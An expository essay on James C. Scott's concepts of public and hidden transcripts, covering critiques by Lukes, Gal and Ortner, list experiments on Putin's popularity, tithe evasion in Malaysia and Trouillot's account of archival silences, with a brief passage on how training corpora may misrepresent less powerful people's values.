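# Public and hidden transcripts and the written record of subordinate groups

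## What people say to power and what they say among themselves

James C. Scott (1936–2024), an American political scientist and anthropologist, introduced the concepts of the public transcript and the hidden transcript in his 1990 book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*. The public transcript is what passes openly between people who hold power and people who live under it. The hidden transcript is what either side says and does when the other cannot see or hear. Scott wrote mainly about subordinate groups, meaning people who depend on others, or whom others can punish, and who cannot safely contradict them. His examples are usually slaves, serfs, tenants, untouchables, prisoners and labourers. He argued that an observer who sees only the public transcript will tend to overestimate how far subordinate people consent to the relationship. This matters to historians because powerful people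 wrote much of what survives from the past and could read a good deal of the rest.

### Mrs Poyser and the squire

Scott illustrated the distinction with a scene from George Eliot's novel *Adam Bede* (1859). Mrs Poyser and her husband are tenant farmers in the English Midlands, and their landlord is old Squire Donnithorne, whom she considers mean and underhand. For the past year she has composed speeches to him in her head but delivered none of them. When she sees him approach the farm, she guesses that he wants her husband to do something for him without pay. When he reaches the door, she curtsies and greets him as his servant.

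The squire has come to propose that the Poysers give up some of their corn fields to an incoming neighbour and take on extra pasture, which would mean more dairy work for Mrs Poyser. When her husband hesitates, the squire hints that the newcomer would gladly have the Poysers' own farm as well. Mrs Poyser then breaks in, determined to speak even if they lose their home for it. The squire makes for his horse, but she follows him into the yard and keeps telling him what she thinks of him as he leaves. Her husband is alarmed, but she says she will feel easier all her life for having spoken.

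The curtsy belongs to the public transcript, and the speeches she keeps to herself belong to the hidden one until she speaks out in the farmyard. Scott noticed that her fluency comes from practice, because she has had the words ready for months. He also noticed that she speaks for other people. In the following chapter the neighbouring farmhouses repeat her speech with delight, which suggests that they had been nursing similar speeches. In the seventh chapter of his book, which circulates online as Claustrophobia Collective's *The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups* (2009), Scott wrote that she felt great relief after shouting at the squire to his face, and presumably had not felt it, or not enough of it, after cursing him behind his back. He therefore saw more reason to treat the private anger as preparation for the outburst than as a substitute for it.

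A novel is odd evidence for a claim about social life. Scott defended the choice by pointing to Eliot's powers of observation, in a remark that appears in *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, an essay on his book. A novel's narrator can also follow Mrs Poyser from her own thoughts to the door and back again, while an estate archive would hold at most a steward's note about a troublesome tenant. The scene illustrates the two transcripts but cannot show how common the gap between them was. It is also a mild case, because Mrs Poyser employs servants herself and risks her lease, whereas a slave who said the same things risked a flogging or worse.

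### The two transcripts defined

*Analyzing peasant consciousness* quotes Scott's definitions with their page numbers. The public transcript is "the open interaction between subordinates and those who dominate". The hidden transcript is "discourse that takes place 'offstage,' beyond direct observation by powerholders". Scott used "transcript" to mean everything that passed between the parties, including gestures and expressions, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Most hidden transcripts have never existed as text.

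Offstage talk can confirm or contradict what people say to their superiors, so Scott did not define the hidden transcript as truthful or the public one as false. His examples mostly show contradiction, however, and critics have questioned whether he read too much resistance into them.

Subordinates perform deference because it protects them and sometimes brings rewards. A tenant curtsies to keep the farm, and a labourer agrees with the foreman to have work next week. Scott described deference as a kind of tax that dominant groups collect in posture, verbal formulas and acts of humility, along with labour, grain and cash. The powerful also have reasons to perform. Rule is easier to maintain when it looks natural and unanimous, so they put effort into parades, state ceremonies and rituals of apology, and avoid looking weak or ridiculous in front of those they rule. Scott illustrated this with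 George Orwell's essay "Shooting an Elephant". Its narrator, a colonial policeman in Burma, kills an elephant that he sees no need to kill, because a crowd is watching and he cannot let himself be laughed at.

People disguise their views more when the power over them is more menacing. A worker with a contract and a union can disagree with a manager about some things and roughly predict the consequences. A slave whose owner can beat or sell him on a whim can't tell which remark will be the wrong one, so he keeps to formulas that have proved safe, and his speech becomes more uniform and less informative. Scott arranged the audiences a slave might have along a scale, and a version adapted from him in Dissident Voice (2022) runs from a harsh overseer to the people the slave trusts most. A slave may be more guarded with a fellow slave on the next plantation than he is at home. "Hidden" is therefore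 always relative to a particular listener, and one person may have several hidden transcripts.

Deference is more unanimous under harsher domination, so the open record contains the most signs of consent where those signs are least reliable. Scott directed this argument against theories of hegemony, which hold that rule depends on the ruled accepting it as just or inevitable. He wrote that public behaviour under domination supplies "a constant stream of evidence that appears to support an interpretation of ideological hegemony". His point about the evidence holds even if the theories are right, because a peasant who believes in the landlord's right to rule may leave the same traces as one who pretends to.

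The powerful also have a hidden transcript, because there are things they cannot say in front of the people they rule. The publisher's description of the book, which a blog reposted under the heading *James C Scott* (2019), calls it a private dialogue about practices and goals of rule "that cannot be openly avowed". A landlord who speaks publicly of his care for his tenants may discuss with his steward how much rent they will bear. Landlords, officials and officers conducted a fair part of this private business in letters, minutes and memoranda, and had offices in which to keep them. Later readers are therefore more likely to find a written record of their hidden transcript than of that of the people they ruled.

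### Four kinds of speech

Scott sorted the political speech of subordinate groups into four kinds, from the safest to say in public to the most dangerous. Traces of all four appear in a case he took from the historian E. P. Thompson, the English forests of the early eighteenth century. Estate owners and the Crown were restricting customary rights to hunt, graze animals, cut turf and gather fuel on land they now claimed as theirs alone, and Parliament backed them with the death penalty. Many villagers thought they still held those rights.

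The safest kind of speech flatters the rulers' picture of themselves, because it accepts the terms on which they justify their position. It still leaves subordinates some room to pursue their own interests. Slaveholders in the American South claimed to care for their slaves as a father would, and slaves could appeal to that claim when they asked for better food or a garden plot. In the forest districts, villagers swore loyalty to the government, but Bishop Trelawny complained at the time that the same people worked secretly to subvert it.

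**The hidden transcript proper.** Offstage, people can safely voice the anger and claims of right that they suppress in public, as long as they can trust everyone present. Scott admitted that no direct evidence of this talk survives in the forest case, because nobody recorded what cottagers said while they set their traps or shared a rabbit stew. He inferred the hidden transcript from the scale of the poaching, which he thought could hardly have gone on without a shared sense that it was justified. The inference is reasonable, but hunger would also have led to a good deal of poaching, and we cannot distinguish the two motives from the deeds alone.

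Disguised speech in public includes rumours, folktales, songs, jokes, euphemisms and anonymous threats. Speakers hide either their meaning or their identity so that they can speak to the powerful, or in front of them, without being punished. For example, someone in the forest districts sent a gamekeeper an unsigned threatening letter.

In an **open break**, a person says the hidden transcript directly to the powerful, as Mrs Poyser does. The review *The Arts of Resistance* quotes Scott's preface on the "political electricity" of such moments. They are rare because they are dangerous, and they come most easily to people with nothing more to lose. Shortly before they were hanged, two convicted deer-stealers declared that deer were wild animals and that the poor, "as well as the rich, might lawfully use them".

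Very little of this was written down in proportion to how often people said it. Oaths of loyalty were routine and official. The anonymous letter and the condemned men's claim were exceptional, and historians know of them because people in authority had reason to notice them. The talk over the stew was presumably the most common, but it left no written record.

Scott coined the word infrapolitics for quiet, disguised or deniable resistance that observers do not count as politics. He was thinking of infrared light, which is invisible, and of infrastructure, because he thought this resistance supports open politics. It includes poaching, pilfering, dragging one's feet at work, feigning ignorance and paying rents in poor-quality goods. It can also include silence. When the authorities prosecuted a blacksmith for breaking down a dam that had created a fish pond, they could not find a witness against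 him within five miles.

In Scott's account, talk and action support each other. In the chapter that Claustrophobia Collective reposted, he gave the example of slaves who took grain, chickens or hogs from their masters. In public, the master's word for this, theft, prevailed. Among themselves, Scott surmised, slaves regarded it as taking back the product of their own labour; they admired those who did it undetected and despised anyone who informed. A reader who knows only the plantation's account will find an accurate but incomplete description of the act, along with the owner's moral judgement, and no sign that the slaves' judgement is missing.

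### Where backstage talk grows, and who polices it

A hidden transcript needs a place where people can develop it together. A person alone can resent a master, but people have to meet to form a shared view of what he owes them and what they may take from him. Scott thought the best places for this, which he called social sites, were those least watched, where everyone present lived under the same kind of domination and trusted the others. His standard example is the slave quarters, where slaves could, in relative safety, speak the words of anger and revenge that they "must normally choke back" before their masters. Taverns and secret religious meetings served the same purpose elsewhere.

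According to a summary of Scott's argument in Dissident Voice, elites try to shrink the hidden transcript by taking away the places where people share it and by isolating people from one another. Groups therefore differ in how much of a hidden transcript they can have. Field slaves who lived together in quarters had more opportunity to build one than a lone domestic servant who slept in her employer's house.

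Subordinates also discipline one another. Scott observed that they can usually see how their fellows behave in front of the master, while the master can rarely follow what goes on offstage. Someone who ingratiates himself with a superior will therefore have to answer for it when he returns to his peers. The penalties run from teasing and insult to violence, as when prisoners beat an informer. In factories, sociologists found that the censure of workmates often outweighed the wish for more pay and kept individuals from producing more than the group thought proper. Scott argued that this pressure makes quiet resistance possible, since one informer can ruin it. But peers' power over the speaker also affects what people say backstage. A slave who felt some loyalty to the owner, or a worker who liked the foreman, had reason to keep quiet about it among friends.

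### From a Malaysian village to a general theory

Scott came to these ideas through fieldwork. According to Monoskop's *James C. Scott*, he earned his doctorate in political science at Yale in 1967 and taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison until 1976, when he returned to Yale. His first book was about political ideology in Malaysia. *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), which he wrote to understand how peasant revolutions happen, established his reputation in the study of rural politics.

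From 1978 to 1980 Scott worked in a village of 70 households in Kedah, a rice-growing state in north-western Malaysia. His *Weapons of the weak* (1985) described relations there between rich and poor after double-cropping and harvesting machines arrived. In *The Journal of Resistance Studies' Interview with James C Scott* (Vinthagen, 2020), he recalled poor villagers who tried to hold off the machines that were taking their work, shamed the rich, stole from them on a small scale, and paid as little as they could of an Islamic tithe, using bad rice with dirt and stones in it. Nobody was planning a revolt, held marches or signed petitions, and scholars in his own discipline, political science, would have recorded no political activity.

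In the preface to the 1990 book, Scott explained what led him from the village study to the two transcripts. The poor of the village spoke one way when the rich were present and another among themselves, and the rich did the same. The earlier book already has a section titled "Conformity and the Partial Transcript". The later one extends the idea to slavery, serfdom, caste and prison across several centuries, so he had to rely on other people's published work, memoirs and novels. The village evidence is firmer because Scott heard both kinds of speech himself, though gathering it from 70 households took two years and the slow building of trust. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he turned to the other side of the relationship and asked how governments make people legible, that is, easy to see, count and manage.

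### What a reader of the written record can learn

Scott's problem, once one for historians and anthropologists, now also applies to language models. A language model is a program that predicts the next word or piece of a word. It is trained on a corpus of more text than anyone could read, largely web pages, books, articles and computer code, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit that text better. The model can more easily produce phrasings and opinions that are common in the corpus, while speech that nobody wrote down can reach it only through other people's descriptions.

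If most text was written where powerful people could read it, a reader, or a model trained on that text, can misjudge the values of less powerful people in two ways. Their speech may be absent, as the cottagers' talk is, and somebody else's account of them takes its place. Or it may be present but misleading, because they composed it for a landlord, a court or an employer, and a later reader mistakes the deference for an opinion. More text of the same kind does not correct the second error, since a thousand more oaths of loyalty from the forest districts would only make the villagers look more content.

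People now type to one another much of what their grandparents would only have said aloud, some of it under false names and some on pages that anyone can copy, so the share of backstage talk in a modern corpus has to be measured. It is also unclear whether the people in a fuller record would welcome it. Hidden Literacies' *What It Means to Be "Hidden"* opens with Scott's remark that the historical goal of peasants and other subordinate classes has been "to stay out of the archives".

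## Whether backstage talk shows what people value

Anthropologists and political theorists have disputed, on several grounds, the idea that subordinate people's private talk is good evidence of what they believe. The idea can seem to follow if their public deference is poor evidence, and Scott's image of a mask that comes off behind the scenes encourages it. Survey researchers have since tried to measure how far people's private opinions differ from what they tell a stranger.

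### Thick and thin hegemony

Theories of hegemony often explain obedience by false consciousness, a mistaken view of society that serves the people at the top. Scott divided these theories into a thick version, which he wrote "claims consent", and a thin version, which "settles for resignation". In the thick version, subordinate people believe in the values that justify their subordination, so an untouchable, for example, thinks the caste order is right. In the thin version, they believe only that the order is natural and inevitable, whether or not they think it is just. The social theorist Steven Lukes (2021) discusses both versions at length in *Power A Radical View*.

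Public behaviour cannot show which version is true, or whether either is, because tenants may bow and pay their rent because they think it is fair, because they think it can't be changed, or only because refusing is dangerous. In his study of the Malaysian village, Scott therefore argued that anyone who claims the poor share the values of the rich needs independent evidence from settings where the poor were "least constrained by power relations". By the same reasoning, a bow is no better evidence of resentment than of consent.

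Scott thought the evidence from less constrained settings went against the thick theory. When they could do so safely, untouchable castes in India rejected much of the stigma the caste system attached to them. American slaves drew ideas of liberation and equality from the Old Testament, and in their quarters they justified theft, flight and shirking. Scott also cited the historian Gerald Mullin, who found that slaves in Virginia who addressed their masters while drunk were always "bold", "impudent" or the like. That finding is weaker than it looks, because a master had little reason to record that a drunken slave had been polite.

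Scott argued against the thin theory by comparing the social order to the weather. Even if peasants experience the social order as they experience a drought, nobody calls a drought just, and peasants have always cursed the weather and performed rituals to change it. The poor of the village he called Sedaka told him that protesting against the combine-harvesters made no difference. They had tried to stop the machines and failed, so he took the remark as realism rather than approval. They never brought up land reform themselves, but when he did, almost all of them were enthusiastic, and they often named the acreage that would give a family a comfortable living. Some of that enthusiasm may have come from his raising the subject, but the exchange does show that people can be silent about something they would welcome.

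In the 1990 book Scott added an argument from history. Slaves and peasants have rebelled fairly often and have nearly always lost. If they misjudged their chances, he reasoned, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned. The argument applies to those who rebelled, but many more people in the same conditions never did, and we can't tell from the frequency of revolts whether they were afraid, resigned or content.

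### Whether resignation is a form of hegemony

In *Everyday metaphors of power*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (1990) criticised Scott's use of the term hegemony. A reader commenting beneath *Analyzing peasant consciousness* recalled the gist of his argument, which is that peasants who confine themselves to small acts of resistance do so because they believe their exploitation is inevitable, and that this belief is itself hegemony. On this view, hegemony doesn't require passive acceptance, since people can grumble and pilfer while still being resigned to their position. According to the reader, Mitchell also examined how Scott separates persuasion from coercion, and power from legitimacy.

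Scott had already granted part of this in 1985. He wrote that there was a good deal to be said for a modest idea of hegemony, in which power defines what is realistic and makes other goals seem like idle dreams. But he added that such a theory is about what people think they can get, and no longer about what they think is just. It also leaves out how quickly what is possible can expand. In 1788 French peasants were not discussing the châteaux they would sack in 1789, but anyone who had asked them about the aristocracy and land rights could have heard attitudes consistent with what they later did.

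The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "hegemony". A tenant can believe that his rent is both unjust and permanent, and whether we call his condition hegemony doesn't change what he values. It would matter much more if resignation changed what he wanted. Lukes quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that habit, fear, low expectations and unjust conditions can deform people's choices and even what they wish for their own lives. A woman who has stopped wanting an education she could never have had is sincere when she tells her sister that she doesn't want one. Her subordination has shaped her preference, but her private talk would not reveal a different one.

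Lukes objects mainly to Scott's method of interpreting compliance as tactical when he has no backstage evidence, which Lukes says begs the question. Scott's choice of cases also favors this interpretation. Slavery, serfdom and untouchability rest on open coercion and leave people some space to talk, so one would least expect consent there. Scott allowed for exceptions. He thought people might accept their subordination if they had a prospect of rising out of it, or if the authorities had left them nowhere to speak freely, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps. He also argued that heavy coercion makes people less likely to obey willingly, because someone who obeys under threat needs no further reason to obey. Lukes replied that this is far from obvious.

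Lukes is right about the burden of proof. Scott's case against the thick theory is strong where private speech survives and contradicts public speech, as it does for American slaves. Where no private speech survives, a historian who assumes hidden resentment has no more evidence than one who assumes consent. Scott sometimes extended his conclusions to milder relationships, such as those between teachers and students or bosses and workers, where they apply poorly.

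### Performing for friends

Susan Gal, a linguistic anthropologist, criticised the idea of an unmasked self in a 1995 article on Scott's book. The blog post *Not quite seeing like James C. Scott*, written after Scott's death by a scholar of Russian politics, summarises her case. Scott's theatrical terms suggest that people say what they mean once they are offstage. Gal called his use of the metaphor "shallow" and held that a performance cannot be equated with an authentic self. Anthropologists have long known that people express emotion in artful, conventional forms that vary between cultures. A man who rages against the landlord in a tavern is also using a form of speech that his listeners know and can judge.

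She also objected to the word "transcript" because a transcript is an artefact that somebody makes, usually somebody with power, rather than a neutral copy of what people said. Her other examples came from state socialism, where people spoke so ambiguously that an observer could not sort their words into those of the rulers and those of the ruled.

The best reply to Gal is in the footnotes of Scott's earlier book. Scott wrote there that the opinions of the powerless "are often constrained as well by the opinions of their peers", and that no transcript is "true" in the sense of being wholly unconstrained. He was comparing degrees of constraint. In another note he warned against treating flattery of the rich as merely insincere and offstage values as the truth. His example came from Arnold Strickon's work on gauchos, the cattle hands of an Argentine district, who used a vocabulary of patrons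 and clients in daily life and one of social classes around provincial and national elections. Scott explained that they talked of patrons more often because the situations that called for it came up more often. An observer who heard mostly that vocabulary might conclude from its frequency alone that the gauchos thought like clients.

On this account, both vocabularies belonged to the gauchos and each suited some purposes, so there is little point in asking which one expressed what they really believed. The comparative claim still holds despite Gal's objection, because a man speaks less freely when he could lose his job than when he could lose a friend's good opinion. The 1990 book is more vulnerable to the objection. *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, in its author's reply to the comment on Mitchell, observes that the later book separates the two transcripts more sharply than the earlier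 one and presents resistance as more deliberate.

### Conflict inside the group

The anthropologist Sherry Ortner (1995), in *Resistance and the Problem of Ethnographic Refusal*, complained that studies of resistance pay too little attention to politics among the subordinate. Men and women, parents and children, and older and younger brothers have their own quarrels, many of which have nothing to do with a landlord. She called leaving these out "sanitizing politics". She thought scholars feared giving ammunition to the dominant group, since a writer who describes how poor men treat poor women may seem to side with the people who oppress both.

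One of her examples comes from the anthropologist Brian Fegan, who studied tenants in Central Luzon in the Philippines and was constantly baffled by their contradictory remarks about landlords and the tenancy system. When telling him privately how they got by, many men paused to say that they found some of it distasteful, including stealing from the landlord and working for him as guards, but they asked what else a person with children could do. These men had moral doubts about the quiet resistance that Scott thought subordinate groups admired, and perhaps they could voice those doubts more easily in private to an outsider than to one another.

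Ortner also thought that Scott neglected values that had little to do with resistance. During Scott's fieldwork, villagers passed round a "flying letter" of religious and political prophecy. He printed it in an appendix without analysing it, and his book has no general account of the village's religion. This omission matters for learning what people care about, because a researcher who defines private speech by its contrast with what people tell the landlord will notice remarks about rent and may pass over remarks about God, marriage or a good death. Ortner thought that people under domination often accept, to some extent, the ideas that justify their position, and also keep traditions that let them see through those ideas.

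Ortner connected the neglect of internal conflict with the charge of romanticism that Lila Abu-Lughod had made in her 1990 article "The Romance of Resistance". Abu-Lughod, who had lived with a Bedouin community in Egypt, proposed that scholars use acts of resistance to learn what kinds of power people live under, instead of celebrating those acts as proof that power has failed. In *From the Archives*, Fatima Tassadiq reports a similar worry from the anthropologist John Borneman, who doubted whether tactics for getting through the day should be called politics.

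Scott's defenders can answer that he seldom claimed such tactics overthrow anyone, only that they make life more bearable. Tassadiq also describes research by Jeffrey Witsoe in the Indian state of Bihar, where lower-caste peasants stepped up crop theft and challenges to landlords as a party with a lower-caste leader gained ground. This fits Scott's framework well, since it is roughly what one would expect if the peasants had privately resented their landlords and been waiting for an opportunity to act. But in rural Punjab in Pakistan, Nicolas Martin found that extreme poverty and debt bondage set poor people against one another and kept them from organising against landlords. A researcher who listened only for shared anger at the landlord there would have missed much of the grievance poor people had against each other.

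### How peers can make people sound more defiant

Scott eventually conceded that his division between dominant and subordinate people was too simple. In an interview with Ferron and Oger, he said there are "hidden transcripts in each layer of a group and in every situation". He gave politeness as an example. People spend all day saying pleasant things that misrepresent their opinions, and they open up only as trust grows.

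Peers punish people who seem too fond of a superior, so a labourer who considers the landlord fair may call him a thief in the tavern, for much the same reason that another labourer calls him sir at the gate. Speech among peers can therefore overstate defiance, just as public speech tends to overstate consent. Scott described a small case of this in Sedaka, where a villager called Pak Yah sat on his steps with a few labourers and smallholders. All of them were poor, opposed the ruling party and relied on one another for small favours. Scott knew that this influenced what they said, but he thought the pressure mattered less than a landlord's because the men depended on each other more or less equally.

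A group can also put heavy pressure on its weakest members. Ortner discussed the Indian case of Shahbano, a poor Muslim woman who sued her former husband for support in a civil court. She won, and the decision set off a national controversy because it went against Islamic divorce law. She then wrote an open letter rejecting the money and declaring her solidarity with other Muslims. Zakia Pathak and Rajeswari Sunder Rajan, who had written about the case, saw the letter as her refusal to be an object of the court's protection. Ortner suspected that relatives, friends and neighbours had pushed her to give up money that she badly needed and had sought for ten years. The letter alone cannot settle which reading is right, because she could have written the same words freely or under pressure.

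A historian who has both the public and the private speech of a group has two sets of statements that people shaped for different audiences. Those audiences often push speakers in opposite directions, but a speaker's opinion need not lie halfway between the two sets of statements.

### Preference falsification and the list experiment

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called this behaviour preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. The pressure can come from a secret policeman or from one's neighbours, so the term covers both the labourer at the gate and the labourer in the tavern. Kuran's approach assumes that people hold private preferences which they then misrepresent, and Gal's argument puts that assumption in doubt. But the approach also lets researchers test how many people would answer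 differently if nobody could find out what they had said.

The list experiment is one way to find out. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of a district's tenants support their landlord. She divides 2,000 tenants at random into two groups of 1,000. She shows the first group three items, a new well, a tax on carts and a later market day, and asks how many they support, but not which ones. The average answer is 1.5. The second group gets the same list with the landlord added, and the average is 2.1. Because the groups are random, they should hold much the same views on the first three items, so the difference of 0.6 must come from support for the landlord. This means about 60 per cent of tenants support him. If 80 per cent say they do when she asks them directly, about 20 per cent appear to be hiding their opposition. Tenants may risk an honest answer to the list question because she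 still can't tell which of them oppose him.

*Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, a memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, gives an example from the United States. Respondents in the South counted how many things on a list would make them angry. The average was 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 when the list also included a black family moving in next door, which implies that this would anger 42 per cent of them. They had reason to hide hostility to a less powerful group, so the method can also uncover things that people keep quiet out of shame.

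List experiments have three weaknesses, which the invented district can illustrate.

- The estimates are imprecise. If a typical answer lies about 0.9 from the average, the figure of 60 per cent has a margin of about 8 points either way. With 100 tenants in each group, the margin would be about 25 points.
- The disguise fails at the extremes. A tenant who supports nothing on the longer list has to answer zero, which reveals that he doesn't support the landlord. If he answers one instead, the estimate of support comes out too high.
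- People may undercount longer lists. If 100 of the 1,000 tenants in the second group overlook an item they support, the average falls from 2.1 to 2.0 and the researcher finds ten points of concealment that do not exist. Survey researchers call this artificial deflation.

### Support for Putin

The method is well suited to studying Vladimir Putin's approval ratings, because Russians may be afraid to criticise him to a stranger. According to the Russian investigative outlet iStories (2024), between 85 and 87 per cent of respondents in the Levada Center's monthly polls that year approved of his activities.

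In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) reported a series of list experiments they ran in early 2015, when Putin's ratings were similarly high. They estimated his support at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. In an account published by Columbia University's school of international affairs, Frye put the share of Russians who were not candid at 6 to 7 per cent in the first round and 8 to 9 per cent in a repeat.

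Even these small gaps may overstate how many people hid their views. To check whether the method itself lowered estimates, the researchers ran a placebo list experiment on Fidel Castro, whom Russians had no reason to fear discussing. According to PONARS Eurasia, the basic list contained Aliaksandr Lukashenka of Belarus, Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela, and the longer one added Castro. When asked directly, 60 per cent of respondents supported Castro, but the list estimate was nine points lower. The longer list itself had probably lowered the count, and a similar effect would account for most or all of the gap in Putin's support.

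The same researchers returned to the subject with surveys from late 2020 to mid-2022, including the first months of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated, though they could not be definitive. Taken at face value, their lists put his support 10 to 20 points lower than the polls did, but placebo lists again pointed to artificial deflation. If deflation accounted for nine points, as it did on the Castro list, a gap of one to eleven points would remain. Concealment may have grown since 2015, but the method is too imprecise to show by how much.

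A low estimate of concealment doesn't mean that respondents formed their opinions freely. In an experiment run in four survey waves in 2020 and 2021, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues led some respondents to think of Putin's ratings as relatively low. Those respondents then supported him less, while leading others to think of his ratings as high made no difference. In the largest survey, the researchers combined this with a list experiment, and support fell there too, so some people seem to have changed their minds rather than merely felt safer to speak. Deflation is a smaller worry here, since it should lower both groups' counts by about the same amount. Part of Putin's support therefore appears to be sincere but to depend on the belief that other people support him. If some citizens feign approval, they may raise the published ratings and so help sustain the sincere approval of others.

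### How far concealment varies

Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg in 2019, and Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick in a later article, also used list experiments to study support for the Chinese Communist Party. They reported wider gaps between direct and indirect answers than those in Russia. The difference is plausible, since the Chinese state tolerates less open opposition than Russia did in 2015. Some of the gap may still come from artificial deflation, and we can't infer from a Russian placebo how carefully Chinese respondents count. List experiments also don't reach people who refuse to take part or who don't trust the researcher's promise of anonymity, and both groups may be larger where the state is more repressive.

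The Russian results give reason not to assume that people under an authoritarian government privately oppose it. But they are weak evidence about Scott's cases, because the risks of speaking were different. A Russian who answered a pollster in 2015 ran a small and uncertain risk, whereas a slave who criticised his owner to a stranger could expect a beating if word got back. Researchers also can no longer run list experiments on the slaves and serfs Scott discussed.

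People also conceal more on some topics than on others. Someone may speak freely about food prices and guardedly about the president, so an estimate of concealment on one topic does not apply to another. The method measures only opinions the researcher has thought to ask about. In Sedaka, a list experiment on the harvesting machines would not have uncovered the villagers' enthusiasm for land reform.

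## How speech does or does not become a record

Historians, unlike survey researchers, can't create the records they need by asking questions and writing down the answers. They depend on what other people had a reason to write down, and subordinate groups and their rulers often both had reasons not to. Scott made this argument in his 1989 essay *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, under the heading "Evading the Written Record". He wrote that peasants who poach, desert or underpay their taxes succeed "to the extent that they do not appear in the archives". A man who hides part of his harvest tries to leave no record of it, whereas open movements leave manifestos, minutes, membership lists and police reports.

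Scott argued that officials rarely want to publicise such evasion either, because they would have to admit that their policy is unpopular and their control of the countryside weak. Some local officials also helped falsify the figures sent to their superiors. In Hungary in the early 1950s, peasants who owed the state compulsory deliveries reported less land than they farmed. When a field changed hands, part of it would be left out of the register, and by one estimate 1.3 million acres had gone unrecorded in this way by 1954. Local authorities went along with it because a smaller quota was easier to meet. A historian who relied on the detailed official land registers would therefore underestimate how much land peasants farmed.

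### A tithe that villagers evaded without protest

Scott's fullest example is the zakat, an Islamic tithe on the gross harvest, which poor villagers in Malaysia paid in bad rice. Until 1960 farmers gave this tenth locally and voluntarily, but then the provincial authorities took over its collection and required farmers to register their acreage and yields. Some farmers, especially smallholders and tenants, refused to register. Others declared less land or a smaller crop than they had, and some delivered less rice than even their false declarations required.

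In a local sample that Scott thought was probably representative, farmers delivered on average less than a fifth of the tithe the law required, or fewer than two sacks from a harvest of 100. Nobody protested openly, so a record of the villagers' public statements would contain no objection to the tithe. But when villagers talked to Scott, their opposition was "so unanimous and vehement" that he had little trouble learning how they evaded it.

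The court files would be misleading too. In the longer study behind this example, Scott (1987), in *Resistance without Protest and without Organization*, noted that the authorities had charged only two villagers with non-payment in two decades. Both belonged to the opposition party, while the tithe collector was the local strongman of the ruling party. The government could have prosecuted thousands of people, but it needed rural Muslim votes. Someone reading only the files might conclude that almost everyone paid. Many villagers also suspected the collector of keeping some of the tithe, and Scott wondered whether they kept quiet about this as long as he overlooked their evasions.

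The same villagers gave private tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest workers. Scott took this as evidence that they objected to how the state collected and used the tithe, and not only to giving up grain. Businessmen, growers of other crops and landlords who did not farm paid nothing, and none of the grain had come back to the village for its poor. The gifts support his interpretation, but Scott observed that those to harvest workers also helped larger farmers secure labour at the busiest time of year.

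Evasion can still leave indirect traces. Scott listed changes in grain deliveries from particular districts, unexplained declines in livestock, missed conscription quotas, population movements that may indicate flight, and complaints by landowners about shirking or pilfering. He warned that such evidence shows changes in resistance better than a steady level of it. If farmers withhold four-fifths of the tithe every year, receipts stay flat, and only a comparison with the harvest reveals the evasion.

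Recent figures from the same state, Kedah, show how hard these traces are to interpret. *Kedah padi farmers paid only 10% of tithe due, says MB* (Free Malaysia Today, 2022) reports the chief minister's announcement that the tithe board had collected 5.3 million ringgit from rice farmers in the previous year, although it calculated that they owed 51.5 million. Officials therefore do sometimes publicise non-compliance. But the chief minister attributed it to poor awareness of the duty to pay, so the public record contains an official's explanation of the farmers' conduct and not their own.

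Some farmers may also have been unable to pay. Ahmad (2026), in *Dulu bayar zakat, kini penerima zakat*, quotes someone whose rice-growing friends earn as little as 300 or 500 ringgit a month, which entitles some of them to receive zakat. Their hardship in 2026 can't explain receipts from five years earlier, but it does mean that a shortfall alone doesn't prove that people are refusing to pay.

### Trouillot's four moments

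Scott's villagers wanted to stay out of the record, but people can also be left out without wanting to be. In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian-American anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) distinguished four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, when others assemble those sources into archives, when historians retrieve facts from the archives to write narratives, and when people decide in retrospect which events were significant. He intended these moments as conceptual tools and acknowledged that they overlap in practice.

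Silences can enter sources as they are made, even when nobody intends to hide anything. Births are under-reported in the records of Caribbean slave plantations, which Trouillot attributed to how planters and overseers kept accounts. Because many slave infants died, overseers often preferred to wait to record a baby until it had survived for some time. They left births out for convenience, though slavery made this a sensible way to keep the books.

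Trouillot's main example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born slave, probably from the Congo, who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution. In July 1802 he broke with the French army, although several of the revolution's best-known generals had joined it by then. For months he held out in the northern mountains against the French and those generals, including Henry Christophe. When the generals changed sides again, Sans Souci was reluctant to serve under men he thought had betrayed the cause. Christophe invited him to a meeting, where Christophe's soldiers killed him with bayonets.

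Few sources about Colonel Sans Souci ever existed. Christophe commissioned a portrait of himself, but no image of Sans Souci is known. Sans Souci first appears in writing in the account of a minor French official whom the rebels captured in 1791. The official spent one night in Sans Souci's camp and called him "a very bad lot".

The papers that the French commander Rochambeau preserved contain more than fifty entries on Fressinet, a French general of little importance in the war. They have eleven on Christophe and one on Sans Souci, although Sans Souci had forced both the French and their allies to change their tactics. A researcher who ranked the three men by number of entries would get their order of importance nearly backwards.

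Even so, published works gave the colonel's rank, his first name and his part in the 1791 uprising, which was enough for later historians to describe him. Most writers left these facts out. They told the war as a struggle between the French and the revolutionaries, so the fighting among the black forces became a minor detail. Trouillot could recover the colonel by rearranging facts that were already available, but nobody can do the same for a baby whom the overseer never entered in the books.

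The colonel also lost significance in retrospect. Christophe became king of northern Haiti and built a palace called Sans Souci within yards of where his soldiers had killed the colonel, who had the same name. Several foreign writers traced the palace's name to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. Trouillot thought Christophe was performing a ritual to absorb his enemy, and pointed to a similar story about the founding of the West African kingdom of Dahomey. The location makes coincidence unlikely, but the ritual remains a conjecture. Educated Haitians also passed over the colonel, because his death was an embarrassment in the story of their ancestors' victory. The people who silenced him included former slaves and their descendants as well as the French.

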